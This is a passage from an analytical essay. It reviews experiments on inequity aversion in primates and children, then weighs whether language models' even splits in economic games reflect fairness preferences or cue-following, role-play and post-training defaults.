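The small sample and the order of testing are also reasons for caution. Only three bonobos were tested with each distributor, and the main finding depends on the three in the machine group, who all had their sessions with a partner first. They did so because the researchers had to rerun the machine sessions without a partner. At first the apparatus could not drop food into the empty compartment, and the subject never saw which piece would have gone there. The order may not explain the result, since refusals generally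 rose from session to session, which should have added refusals to the later sessions without a partner. The faulty sessions also gave very similar results.

In a second experiment, the same six bonobos traded tokens with a person. The researchers combined the results with the bonobo data from *Are Apes Inequity Averse?* (Bräuer, Call and Tomasello, 2009), which had found no inequity aversion when it analyzed three ape species together. Across the nine bonobos in the combined data, the odds of completing a trade were 3.25 times as high when the partner got the same food as when it got better food. Each dataset also showed the effect by itself, which matters because the researchers had a reason to look at bonobos separately only after seeing the older data.

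The analysis is weaker than its 2,027 trials suggest. The statistical model allowed each bonobo its own general tendency to trade but assumed that unequal rewards affected all of them equally, so a strong reaction in one or two animals could look like a reliable effect in the species. The researchers found that the effect survived when they removed any one pair of animals, but each bonobo belonged to several pairs, so this check doesn't show how much the effect depends on one individual. The experiment also can't separate inequity aversion from either kind of disappointment, because a person always gave the rewards and no session had an empty compartment.

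### Pooling 23 studies

The small samples are a reason to analyze many experiments together. Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, asked other researchers for their trial-by-trial data and obtained it for 23 studies, covering 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species. In every study, an animal had to do a task and could accept or refuse what it got, and 20 of the studies used token trades. In Ritov and colleagues' list, six studies had originally reported inequity aversion, five had found it only in some animals or conditions, and twelve had not found it.

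Ritov and colleagues labeled each condition in two ways. A condition counted as unequal if a partner was present and got better food, or the same food for less work. It counted as presenting better food if a person handled such food or a partner ate it. A grape placed in an empty cage therefore presents better food without creating inequality. They then fitted logistic regressions, which relate the probability p of a refusal to a label X that is either 1 or 0:

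log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bX.

The odds of refusing are p / (1 − p). Changing X from 0 to 1 multiplies these odds by e^b, the odds ratio, so a coefficient b of zero means X has no effect. Ritov and colleagues allowed both a and b to vary between species, studies and individual animals, which prevents many trials from a few monkeys from being counted as many independent results. The figures for all species are below, with odds ratios calculated from the published coefficients.

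| Comparison | Studies | Animals | Coefficient b (95% interval) | Odds ratio (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal conditions against all others | 23 | 302 | 0.257 (−0.029 to 0.543) | 1.29 (0.97 to 1.72) | 0.09 |
| Better food presented against not presented | 23 | 302 | 0.513 (0.108 to 0.955) | 1.67 (1.11 to 2.60) | 0.03 |
| Unequal conditions against others that presented better food | 17 | 244 | −0.001 (−0.392 to 0.347) | 1.00 (0.68 to 1.41) | 0.99 |

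The second regression alone does not favor disappointment over inequity aversion, which could also raise the coefficient because nearly every unequal condition presents better food. The third regression removes this overlap by using only conditions that presented better food. Among these, whether a partner was treated better made no difference on average. The result was much the same when Ritov and colleagues kept only the species in which someone had reported inequity aversion, so species that nobody expected to show the effect were not diluting it.

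The pooled data make an average effect in capuchins as large as the one from 2003 look unlikely, but smaller effects remain possible. With the same labels, the 2003 capuchins refused 60% of the time on average in the two unequal conditions and 25% in the other two, an odds ratio of 4.5. The interval for the first comparison in the pooled capuchin data ends at about 2.7. If animals refuse 20% of the time when better food is only presented, the interval for the third comparison across all species is compatible with refusal rates from 14% to 26% when a partner gets it. For capuchins alone, the third comparison has only three studies and 30 monkeys. The estimated odds ratio is about 1.4 in the direction of inequity aversion, with an interval reaching 2.3, which is weak evidence either way.

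Ritov and colleagues registered the first analysis before they collected the data, but the other two were exploratory, so the case for disappointment is less secure than the failure to confirm inequity aversion. Seven eligible studies are missing, but only one of them had reported a positive result, so including them probably wouldn't have changed much. More seriously, the data do not record what each animal had eaten earlier, so the researchers could not test frustration as an explanation. They also could not separate disappointment in the food from disappointment in a person, because only two of the studies, those on chimpanzees and macaques, used a machine.

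The title is also broader than the evidence. Ritov and colleagues excluded tasks in which an animal chooses between two divisions, such as the drawers that male capuchins pulled. They also excluded all the dog studies, which have often reported inequity aversion and usually measure how many commands a dog obeys before it stops. They did not test whether the effect depends on features such as seating or the animals' relationships, and they write that some species may show inequity aversion in other settings.

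The only bonobos in the pooled data are the five from 2009, and an effect in one species could exist without showing up in an average across 18, so the newer experiments do not contradict the pooled result. The studies on the other side are not entirely independent, since Jan Engelmann is an author of both the chimpanzee experiment and the meta-analysis, although a different group ran the macaque experiment. Despite this disagreement, *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning*, a study of how people pick up attitudes to unfairness, still describes concerns for fairness as "well documented" in primates and dogs.

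### What people do in similar tests

Finding no effect in animals would mean little if the tests could not detect social comparison in anyone. Ritov and colleagues point to one study of adults and one of children that used comparable procedures and found social comparison beyond disappointment. In the study of children, *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children*, McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues (2013) recruited children aged four to nine in parks around Boston. An experimenter put candy on two trays, typically one piece for the child who would decide and four for a child sitting opposite. The deciding child could pull a green handle to give both children their candy or a red handle to give neither child any.

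McAuliffe and colleagues tested whether children were protesting against the experimenter by having her choose some of the divisions and letting shuffled cards determine the others. The 64 pairs facing divisions of one against four rejected them about equally often either way. This comparison is cleaner than the one between a person and a machine because the experimenter was present and handled the candy every time, and only her control over the division changed.

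Other children played alone, and the candy on the other tray went back into the bag. They still often rejected one piece when the other tray held four, so human children also show something like disappointment. But children of every age rejected this division more often when another child would have received the four pieces. When the deciding child had four pieces and the other tray held one, only the eight- and nine-year-olds rejected more often with a partner than alone, and children playing alone almost always accepted.

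Human adults may respond to both features as well. McAuliffe and colleagues cite an ultimatum game by Sanfey and colleagues in which people rejected unequal offers from a person more often than the same offers from a computer, but still rejected many of the computer's. Disappointment in an animal is therefore no evidence that it lacks social comparison, and a test has to measure what the partner adds to the animal's response.

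Unlike a monkey that refuses cucumber, a child who rejects one piece against the other child's four leaves both children with nothing. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, accepting has a utility of 1 − 3α and rejecting 0, so a child with α above 1/3 should reject. The children's results therefore show that researchers can detect social comparison with a refusal task, but not that every animal version is equally sensitive.

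In *Human children but not chimpanzees make irrational decisions driven by social comparison*, Herrmann, Haux and colleagues (2019) gave children and chimpanzees the same choice. The subject could take three items while the partner got six, or take two while the partner got one. Taking two makes sense only for someone who cares what the partner gets. In the formula, the first option has a utility of 3 − 3α and the second 2 − β, so the second is better when 3α − β exceeds 1. In a control version, the options were three against six and two against five. The subject is three behind in both, so taking three always has the higher utility. Herrmann and colleagues tested 96 Kikuyu children in rural Kenya and 15 chimpanzees in Kenya and Leipzig. The table gives the share of choices for three items.

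| Subjects | When the alternative was 2 for self, 1 for partner | When the alternative was 2 for self, 5 for partner |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 9–10 | 50% | 84.5% |
| Children aged 5–6 | 73% | 79.2% |
| Chimpanzees | 88.3% | 75% |

The older children gave up an item about half the time when doing so put them ahead. Confusion can't easily explain this, because they mostly took three in the control version. They may instead have cared about proportions, since one side gets twice as much as the other in both options of the main test. Herrmann and colleagues checked this by letting older children choose between three items for themselves and six for the other side, or two and four, which also have equal proportions. The children took three in 74% of trials.

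The chimpanzees showed no sign of social comparison. They took three items slightly more often when the alternative would have put them ahead, the opposite of what social comparison predicts. Nobody handed them a disappointing reward, so this evidence comes from outside the refusal task, and it agrees with the chimpanzee results with the machine. The positive result in older children is evidence of comparison but not of fairness, because they accepted fewer items to be ahead and the study offered no equal division that they might have preferred.

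### Lessons for testing any subject

In the original trade, the partner was better off, better food was in view, and a person chose to give that food to someone else, all at the same time. A test should vary such features separately. If each can be present or absent, two features need four conditions and three need eight. Schino, Francesconi and Addessi (2025) took the same approach in *Does Knowledge of the Partner's Need Affect Food Sharing*, when they studied whether capuchins share less with a partner that has just eaten. They used an opaque partition to separate whether the partner had eaten from whether the subject had seen it eat. For a language model, the features to separate would include the division itself and the wording around it.

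Changing one feature of an experiment often changes another by accident. For example, replacing the experimenter with a machine also left no person in the room. The children's experiment avoided this problem by using cards, which allowed the experimenter to stay. When no such substitute is available, an extra condition can measure the side effect, as the sessions with equal rewards did for macaques.

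A test also needs a comparison group that researchers already know has the trait, and that group should take the same version of the test. McAuliffe, Benjamin and Warneken (2022), in *Reward type influences adults' rejections of inequality*, found that the type of reward affects how often adults reject unequal divisions in a game designed for children. If a group known to object to inequality does not object in a particular version, a new subject's failure to object in that version is only weak evidence that the subject lacks the trait.

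The choices of five- and six-year-olds in Kenya did not differ significantly between the two versions of the test, but this does not show that children of this age don't compare themselves with others. Boston children of the same age rejected smaller shares more often when another child would get the larger one. The two groups grew up in different places, but their tests also differed, since one offered a way to get ahead and the other a way to avoid falling behind. Before testing, researchers should decide how small an effect would still matter, then check whether the interval around their result excludes it. For capuchins, the pooled data exclude an effect as large as the one in 2003 but not one that doubles the odds of refusing.

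## The case that language models have fairness dispositions

Researchers can collect thousands of choices from a language model and vary the stakes, the wording and the other player. Trade experiments with capuchins have small samples because the animals need long practice before they can take part. With a model, researchers can therefore argue for a fairness disposition from a whole pattern of choices instead of a few refusals. On this view, a chooser has a preference if its choices are consistent with one another, respond to incentives, and fit a stable utility function. A model would count as having a fairness disposition if the function that fits its choices gives weight to how money is divided, regardless of how the model works internally.

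### Why a pattern of choices might be enough

Two kinds of theory in the philosophy of mind support this view. One kind, the dispositional account, defines a desire by the actions it leads to. In Robert Stalnaker's version, from *Inquiry* (1984), to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. For example, if the rules of a dictator game double whatever the model gives away, a model that wants equal earnings and understands the rule should give 33 out of 100, because it then keeps 67 and the other player gets 66.

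Daniel Dennett, an interpretationist, argued that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it reliably predicts its behavior. People can often predict a chess program's next move by assuming that it wants to protect its queen, and for Dennett that is enough for the program to have that desire. By the same reasoning, a language model wants equal shares if attributing that desire to it predicts its choices in unfamiliar games better than any rival description does.

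On both accounts, a model can have a fairness disposition even if it learned to split evenly from human text or from people who scored its answers. Children also learn to share from adults who praise them for it. However, both accounts require the model to favor equal shares in many different situations. If it gives half only in the standard $100 game, saying that it wants equal shares doesn't predict well what it does elsewhere.

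### From early games to punishment

The early studies found part of such a pattern. Brookins and DeBacker (2023), in *Playing Games with GPT*, found that GPT-3.5 favored fairness more than people do in the dictator game and cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma. Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, had a GPT model spend budgets at varying prices, including budgets it could share with another person. The model's choices matched those of a utility maximizer more closely than human subjects' choices did, although how closely depended on the wording.

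*A Turing Test of Whether AI Chatbots Are Behaviorally Similar to Humans* (Mei et al., 2024) estimated that chatbots played several games as if they were maximizing the average of their own and their partner's payoffs. Taken literally, this objective favors a larger total but not an even split, because every split of $100 averages $50 per player. Rejected offers are better evidence of a concern for how money is divided. Later studies of the ultimatum game, summarized in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026), found that models reject low offers unless the prompt tells them to act as purely rational maximizers.

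Third-party punishment is harder to explain as a safe, uncontroversial answer, since the observer gives up money to hurt someone. In *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked simulated agents to judge 60 divisions of $30 between two other players. Each time, the agent could accept the division and receive $10, or pay part of the $10 to wipe out everything the divider had kept. They tested five models and compared them with human participants.

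Agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o came closest to the human pattern. They punished unfair divisions but not fair ones, and they punished very unfair divisions more often than people did. LLaMA-3 punished often but distinguished less between degrees of unfairness, DeepSeek-v3 punished nearly all unfair divisions, largely regardless of the cost, and Qwen-2.5 rarely punished at all. These results are therefore evidence about particular models, all of them now old.

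The GPT agents' restraint in punishing fair dividers also counts against plain envy. An observer with $10 has less than either player when they split the $30 evenly. In the three-player version of Fehr and Schmidt's formula, an observer with α = 1 and β = 0 has a utility of 5 after accepting that split. Paying $1 to wipe out the divider's $15 raises it to 6. An envious observer would therefore sometimes punish a fair divider, if punishment were cheap enough.

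A more serious problem is that each agent's prompt contained a personality profile giving its levels of empathic concern, moral identity, altruistic tendency and social responsibility. When agents in another part of the work rated their willingness to help, donate or volunteer, the altruistic-tendency score was the strongest predictor of GPT-4o's answers. The profiles may also explain some of the punishment. An experiment without them would be better evidence of what the models do by default.

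### Estimating α and β for a model

A utility function makes the claim of a preference more precise, because its weights predict choices that nobody has yet observed. Researchers can work out a responder's α, the weight on being behind in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, from the smallest offer it accepts in the ultimatum game. If that offer is a share s of the total, accepting it must be worth about as much as rejecting it, so s − α(1 − 2s) = 0, which gives

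α = s / (1 − 2s).

Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, used this approach on Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google. They varied the stakes from 2 to 10 units, used whole-number offers, and repeated each configuration 100 times at a temperature of 1.0. They set the threshold for α at the lowest offer the model accepted more than half the time, and estimated β from the model's average offer as proposer.

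The estimates for Gemma were about 0.45 for α (aversion to being behind) and 0.54 for β (aversion to being ahead). Corazzini and colleagues give typical human values as 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β, so Gemma seems to reverse the usual human order.

But this α does not fit the behavior that Corazzini and colleagues describe. Solving the equation for s gives s = α / (1 + 2α), so a responder with an α of 0.454 should refuse anything below about 24% of the total. Gemma should therefore refuse offers of 1 and 2 units out of 10. Yet they put its threshold close to 1 unit and conclude that it accepts any positive offer. Accepting 1 unit out of 10 gives a responder a utility of 1 − 8α, which is negative unless α is 0.125 or less.

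The small stakes may have caused the mismatch. With whole-number offers, accepting 1 unit out of N shows only that α is at most 1/(N − 2). This upper limit is 1 for a stake of 3 units, 0.5 for 4 and 0.125 for 10. A stake of 2 sets no limit because 1 unit is an even split. Someone who mistook these limits for estimates and averaged them over stakes of 3 to 10 would get 0.34, even if the responder's α were zero. This is only a guess, because Corazzini and colleagues do not explain how they combined the stakes, and 0.34 does not match 0.45. Either way, a responder that accepts every positive offer has given no evidence that it dislikes receiving less than the other player.

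Their β is also uncertain, because the linear formula predicts that a player keeps either all the money or half of it, so no single β corresponds to an average gift between those two outcomes. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) avoids this restriction for human players by using a logarithmic function of money. Even then, weights estimated from people's choices in other games predict an average dictator gift of 16%, well below the 28% in Engel's pooled data. Human preferences don't carry over fully between games either, so it would be unfair to demand more consistency from models.

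If fear of rejection played no part, Gemma's near-even offers suggest a β of at least 1/2. The reversed order remains after the correction, and the gap is even wider. This pattern describes a player that makes generous offers and accepts unfair ones. I would be cautious about calling it inequity aversion, since a player that simply valued the other player's money would also accept every offer.

### Separating preferences from noise

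A single threshold also doesn't show how consistent the choices are. A common remedy is to assume that a chooser picks better options more often, but not always, with the probability of option a proportional to e^(kU(a)), where U(a) is the option's utility and k is the chooser's precision. Suppose a responder with α = 0.5 gets an offer of 20 out of 100. Accepting has a utility of −10 and rejecting has a utility of 0. The responder accepts 27% of the time if k is 0.1 and 45% of the time if k is 0.02. Anyone who ignored this difference in precision could mistake the higher acceptance rate for a weaker aversion to inequality.

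Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimated preferences and imprecision together, and also allowed for short-sighted planning, a habit of repeating the last move, and random lapses. Apart from a scaling constant, their utility function is

U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE,

where X is the model's money, Y is the other player's, and E is an environmental outcome. The weight m is for money, a is the share of that weight that goes to the other player, q is the dislike of a gap, and e is the weight on the environment. With a and e at zero, this becomes Fehr and Schmidt's formula with α and β both equal to q/m. Estimating a and q separately helps to distinguish generosity from a concern for equality, which Gemma-7B's choices could not do.

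Abels and colleagues had three recent models, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.8 and Muse Glimmer, play 500 scenarios of each of three games. In one game the models contributed to a public good, in another they tried to prevent a shared loss, and in the third they drew on a shared resource. A utility function fitted to one game helped to predict choices in the others, as the interpretationist argument requires. But weights estimated from 15 separate choice tests, which included dictator-style allocations, did not consistently predict play in the games. How much a model gives in a simple allocation task may therefore poorly predict what it does when several goals conflict.

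The transfer between games is probably the best evidence here that models have stable preferences, but the prompts weaken it. Most of them included one of 24 profiles specifying what the model should value. If the same profile was present in both games, some of the stability may come from the profile. A control condition without a profile is more relevant to a model's default preferences.

### Coherent preferences in larger models

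The broadest claim comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes and asked which they preferred, allowing only the answers A and B. Then they fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ. The probability of preferring x to y is

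P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose the better one about 76% of the time.

The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models. Larger models also had fewer preference cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, and the rate fell below 1% in the largest. When the models answered open questions instead of picking a letter, the largest named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems in a meaningful sense and are not just repeating opinions from their training data.

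In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested 12 models for similar properties by having them choose between investments. The models always favored an investment with a higher return and lower risk, and their rankings had almost no cycles. But when both options were the same investment, nine of the 12 gave their favored label an average probability above 95%. Adding a third investment that was worse than the original two also changed how strongly a model preferred one of those two over the other.

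Buchanan and Foster averaged choices over the two orders of the options before checking for cycles, and Mazeika and colleagues did the same before fitting utilities. This is a sensible way to separate a preference from position bias. But the coherence they found is in the averaged choices, and a model may behave less coherently when asked only once.

A model's preferences can be coherent and still unfair. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices between different numbers of lives that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. If the method measures values, GPT-4o values lives very unequally depending on nationality.

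In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell suspected that the forced choice had produced this ranking. When they asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it again favored some countries. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose the midpoint in every comparison. Other models also often give neutral answers. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), "equal preference" and "depends" made up between 48.2% and 100% of answers about stated preferences across 24 models.

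When a model is forced to choose, a trivial tie-breaking rule can produce a consistent ranking. If a model always picked the country whose name came first in the alphabet, its choices would never form a cycle and a utility function would fit them perfectly, but they would not depend on the number of lives. Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities rose smoothly with that number, so the models were responding to more than names.

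The neutral answers don't clearly count against fairness dispositions, because a fair chooser should value all lives equally. But they could also be a polite formula that the model learned in post-training. Khan and colleagues tested only one model in this comparison and calculated preferences differently from Mazeika and colleagues. Their result undermines the ranking of nationalities more than the idea that models have preferences at all. Researchers testing for fairness should allow "no preference" as an answer and check whether their conclusion depends on it.

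### Preferences as incentives

A real preference should presumably affect more than a model's answers to questions about preferences. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first ranked outcomes for each model using forced choices between policies, or between saving lives of different nationalities, religions or species. Utilities fitted to these choices predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, so the models had coherent preferences by the standards of *Utility Engineering*.

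The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. Each model was promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Three other models judged pairs of entries without seeing this promise. Entries written for an outcome the model ranked high beat entries written for one it ranked low 51.2% of the time. The 95% interval was 48.7% to 53.6%, so the result is indistinguishable from chance.

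The models were able to do better, since their entries won 76.8% of comparisons when the prompt stressed the importance of performing well. The promises also had some effect, since entries that would fund something harmful won only 40.5% of comparisons against entries with no sponsor. Some attitudes toward outcomes therefore affected the writing, but the fine-grained rankings from forced choices did not.

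A defender can reply that choosing and trying hard are different things. Someone who would always split a restaurant bill evenly may not write a better essay to earn the chance to do so. I think this reply supports the modest claim that a model will divide things equally when the division is up to it, but not the stronger claim that equality is a goal the model pursues through its other tasks. Zhou and Ackerman did not offer equal or unequal divisions of money as rewards, so we don't yet know whether those would motivate a model any better.

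### A preference of the model or of a character

A wide and stable pattern may still belong to a character the model is playing. By default that character is the helpful assistant, but the same network can write as a miser or a saint. When Abels and colleagues instructed models to dislike inequality or to seek it, the estimated weights broadly followed the instructions. On Dennett's test, the best description of the whole network might then be that it acts as the character in its prompt would, and "it wants equal shares" would be true of only some characters.

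A model's obeying an instruction about values is weak evidence against a default preference. An employee who bargains hard because the firm says so may still care about fairness. Roles that give no reason to divide things differently are a better test. Gemma-7B's average offers stayed between 46% and 48% whether the prompt described the players as male or female, and some models keep to equal splits across many prompts. But when Khan and colleagues had models rate job applicants' cover letters as a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach, the role significantly changed the apparent preference on three of six cultural dimensions.

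Prompts can also change an estimate without assigning any role. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, gave Llama-3.3-70B six worked examples of responses to ultimatum offers and varied how many of the six were acceptances. The smallest offer the model accepted ranged from roughly 10 to 40 out of 100. In the formula above, those thresholds correspond to α values of 0.125 and 2. An α for this model therefore means little without the prompt that produced it.

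The defender can narrow the claim and attribute the disposition only to the default assistant under ordinary prompts. Dispositional accounts allow this, because every disposition has conditions under which it shows itself. A company that deploys the model as an ordinary assistant could then rely on evidence about the default assistant, but it would have to separately test any character it wrote for the model.

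## The case that language models follow cues

A model's choices can be consistent without depending on how money is divided. Most of the tests so far mention two players, a sum of money and a decision about splitting it. If that description alone leads a model to answer 50, it will answer 50 across these tests, and a utility function with a weight on equality will fit its choices well. On the cue-following view, the coherent patterns are real but arise mostly because researchers keep presenting the same cues.

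### Three mechanisms

This view relies on three mechanisms. First, a model can recall the usual answer to a famous game. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) raises this worry about tests of strategic skill, because the training text contains the solutions to well-known games thousands of times. Second, a model can react to a word or role in the prompt. Third, it can fall back on a safe default learned in post-training and split evenly whenever a question looks like a moral one.

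These mechanisms should lead to different behavior. In the dictator game where gifts double, for example, only a model disposed toward equal earnings should switch to giving 33 out of 100. The table shows the behavior expected under that disposition and under each of the three mechanisms, for a model that gives 50 in the standard game.

| Change to the test | Fairness disposition | Recall | Reaction to words or roles | Safe default |
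|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts double, familiar description | Gives 33 | Gives 50 | Gives 50 | Gives 50 |
| Same payoffs, unrecognizable description | Gives 50 | Answer may change | Depends on the new words | Gives 50 if it still looks like a moral question |
| One irrelevant word changes | Gives 50 | Gives 50 | Answer may change | Gives 50 |
| Same model before post-training | No prediction | Gives 50 | Gives 50 | No special tendency to give 50 |

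A safe default makes answers more stable, so a model that gives 50 under every wording may still be following a cue.

### Small changes to the dictator game

Einwiller and colleagues began by asking models to divide $10, with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." They then varied the system prompt, the amount, or the unit, one at a time. The eight units included liters of water and kilograms of rice. Each model answered freely and then converted its own answers into numbers.

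The models differed in how far they deviated from an even split. Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek V3 deviated very little in any setting. This is hard to reconcile with Einwiller and colleagues also listing DeepSeek among the models that became markedly more generous under DeepSeek's long system prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash was erratic, giving far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", two names for the same currency. It also tended to give a larger share of larger sums, whereas people tend to give a smaller share.

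The BTC result is the best evidence here for a reaction to wording, since the division was the same in both cases, but it covers only one pair of words and one model. Claude's stability doesn't distinguish a fairness disposition from a safe default, because either would produce it.

All eight models are now old. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 mostly newer models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 38 games. The Claude models offered 40% to 50% in ultimatum games, but OpenAI's newest models offered less, so near-even offers are not universal. Affonso randomized the labels of the options but did not run the planned versions with other cover stories at scale, so we can't tell from these results whether newer models still react to differences as small as the one between "BTC" and "Bitcoin".

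### Evidence for recall

Most models give far more than people do in the dictator game, so the simplest version of the recall explanation, that models repeat human behavior, doesn't work there. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, compared 12 small open models with pooled human results, and none came within 5 percentage points of the average human gift. If models are recalling something, it is more likely the answer that commentators treat as correct.

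A researcher can test for recall by keeping a game recognizable while changing its payoffs, so that the remembered answer no longer makes sense. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players often defect in the last round because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating always gave the higher payoff, which removed any reason to defect at the end. Qwen3-32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. This pattern probably came from text about how such games usually end.

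Bin Tareaf also changed the ultimatum game so that a responder who rejects an offer gets 40 points. A responder who wants the most points should now reject anything below 40, while one who recalls how people play should reject only offers below about a third of the 100 points. The two explanations predict different responses to offers between those thresholds, so Bin Tareaf showed every model a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50. Only one model, which was trained to reason step by step, put its threshold at 40. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which gave it 7 and 3 points less than rejecting them would have. Bin Tareaf considers this the clearest case of a memorized boundary.

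But concern for the other player could produce the same boundary. Suppose the proposer gets nothing after a rejection, as in the standard game. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a responder with α = 0 and β = 0.2 gets a utility of 40 − 0.2 × 40 = 32 from rejecting. Because α is zero, the utility of accepting an unequal offer equals the offer itself. This responder would also refuse 30 and accept 33. Gemma-7B's choices suggested a β larger than its α, so a model could plausibly have this kind of concern.

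Bin Tareaf also asked the models, outside the games, whether they recognized each game. Their answers did not predict their behavior on any measure. This is some evidence against recall, although a model might draw on text about a game without being able to name it.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the opposite view for repeated prisoner's dilemmas, arguing that many of the situations were too new to have appeared in training, that the models had distinct styles, and that their written reasons adapted to their opponents. The novelty argument is good for a long tournament against other models, but weak for a single request to divide $100, which is close to the version in textbooks.

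### Roles and unstated details

On the role-play account, a language model continues a text as the character in it would. Its training text comes from people with very different values, so to predict the next word well, it has to work out from context who is writing. In 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine published conversations in which the company's LaMDA model described a fear of being turned off. A Google spokeswoman, quoted in a post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, replied that LaMDA tends to go along with "the pattern set by the user". In a dictator game, the model might play a cooperative research participant, since the prompt reads like instructions for an experiment.

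A stated role affects some models' fairness judgments much more than others'. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) examines judgments of proportional divisions, in which each person gets what they consider at least an equal share of the total value. Phi-4-14B judged all of these divisions fair by default, but only 3% when the prompt described the model as selfish. The same change lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's figure only from 82% to 77%.

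A prompt that describes a model as selfish gives it a reason to answer differently, so responses to changes that carry no information are better evidence of cue-following. Bin Tareaf found that reversing the order in which two actions were listed lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. But such uninformative changes had a statistically clear effect in only 8 of 71 comparisons, compared with 56 of 111 for changes to what the models were told or how they were run, such as a new persona or an instruction to reason first. These models were therefore mostly sensitive to changes that could reasonably matter.

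Even a prompt with no stated role leaves out details such as who the recipient is and where the money came from. People in a laboratory bring a real situation with them, but a simulated subject has only what the model infers from the prompt. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, showed how this can spoil an experiment. They gave GPT-4o mini 40 grocery products at 11 prices, from zero to twice the regular price, and asked it to fill in details missing from the prompt. As the current price rose, the model gave higher estimates of what the customer had paid last time, what a competing product cost and how many days remained before the product expired.

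These are sensible guesses about real shops, but an experiment on prices should change only the price. When Gui and Toubia asked the model whether it would buy the product, purchases first rose and then fell as the price went up. In a survey of about 1,000 people, purchases fell as the price rose.

The same problem affects fairness tests. Let f(t, c) be the model's gift when the prompt contains detail t and the model assumes situation c. If changing the detail from t₀ to t₁ also changes the assumed situation from c₀ to c₁, the change in the gift is

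f(t₁, c₁) − f(t₀, c₀) = [f(t₁, c₁) − f(t₀, c₁)] + [f(t₀, c₁) − f(t₀, c₀)].

The first bracket is the effect of the detail itself and the second is the effect of the new assumptions, but a minimal pair measures only their sum.

This complicates the cases both for and against cue-following. If "BTC" led Gemini to assume it was playing a rich trader and "Bitcoin" did not, concern for the recipient could explain the larger gift. That is speculation, but the possibility means a changed answer does not prove that the model is indifferent to the division.

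Adding the customer's demographics to the prompt improved Gui and Toubia's results but did not eliminate the problem. Mentioning details that a shopper would normally ignore can also make them too prominent. Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model what the experiment varies, which improved results for every model they tried. In a fairness test, however, this would also tell the model that it is being tested, which might affect its choices.

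### Equal splits as a safe default

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so large differences between the models suggest that later training matters. Affonso compared several small models in a round-robin tournament. In cooperation games such as the prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time and its later GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. Among Google's models, cooperation rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Recall of the same literature can't easily explain these opposite trends, which also count against the idea that all post-training produces a single cooperative default.

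Direct comparisons of models before and after post-training give similar results. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, used 120 pairs of models, each with and without post-training, to predict what people would do in games. The version without post-training predicted people better in 213 of 235 comparisons on repeated games, while the post-trained version usually did better on games played once. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training moves predictions from what people do toward what they endorse.

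This is only indirect support for a safe default of equal division, because the models were predicting people's choices rather than making their own. In the games played once, post-training also moved predictions toward the game-theoretic equilibrium, which in a dictator game with selfish players is to keep everything. *Whose Norms?* (2026) likewise found that post-training moved models in different directions when they had to weigh cultural norms against personal preferences. It moved Llama toward allowing the preference, and DeepSeek and Mistral toward following the norm.

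Cases where an even split is a poor answer are more informative. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), agents negotiated over resources for projects with different needs, so an unequal division could be better for them jointly. The agents asked for identical amounts in 12.5% of rounds, and in nearly half of those they could have reached a better outcome. The paper calls this "perfunctory fairness", a socially acceptable shortcut that avoids the work of finding out what each side needs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 split equally most often, in 15.9% of rounds. But the agents did something else in seven out of eight rounds, so the shortcut is far from automatic when each side has its own project.

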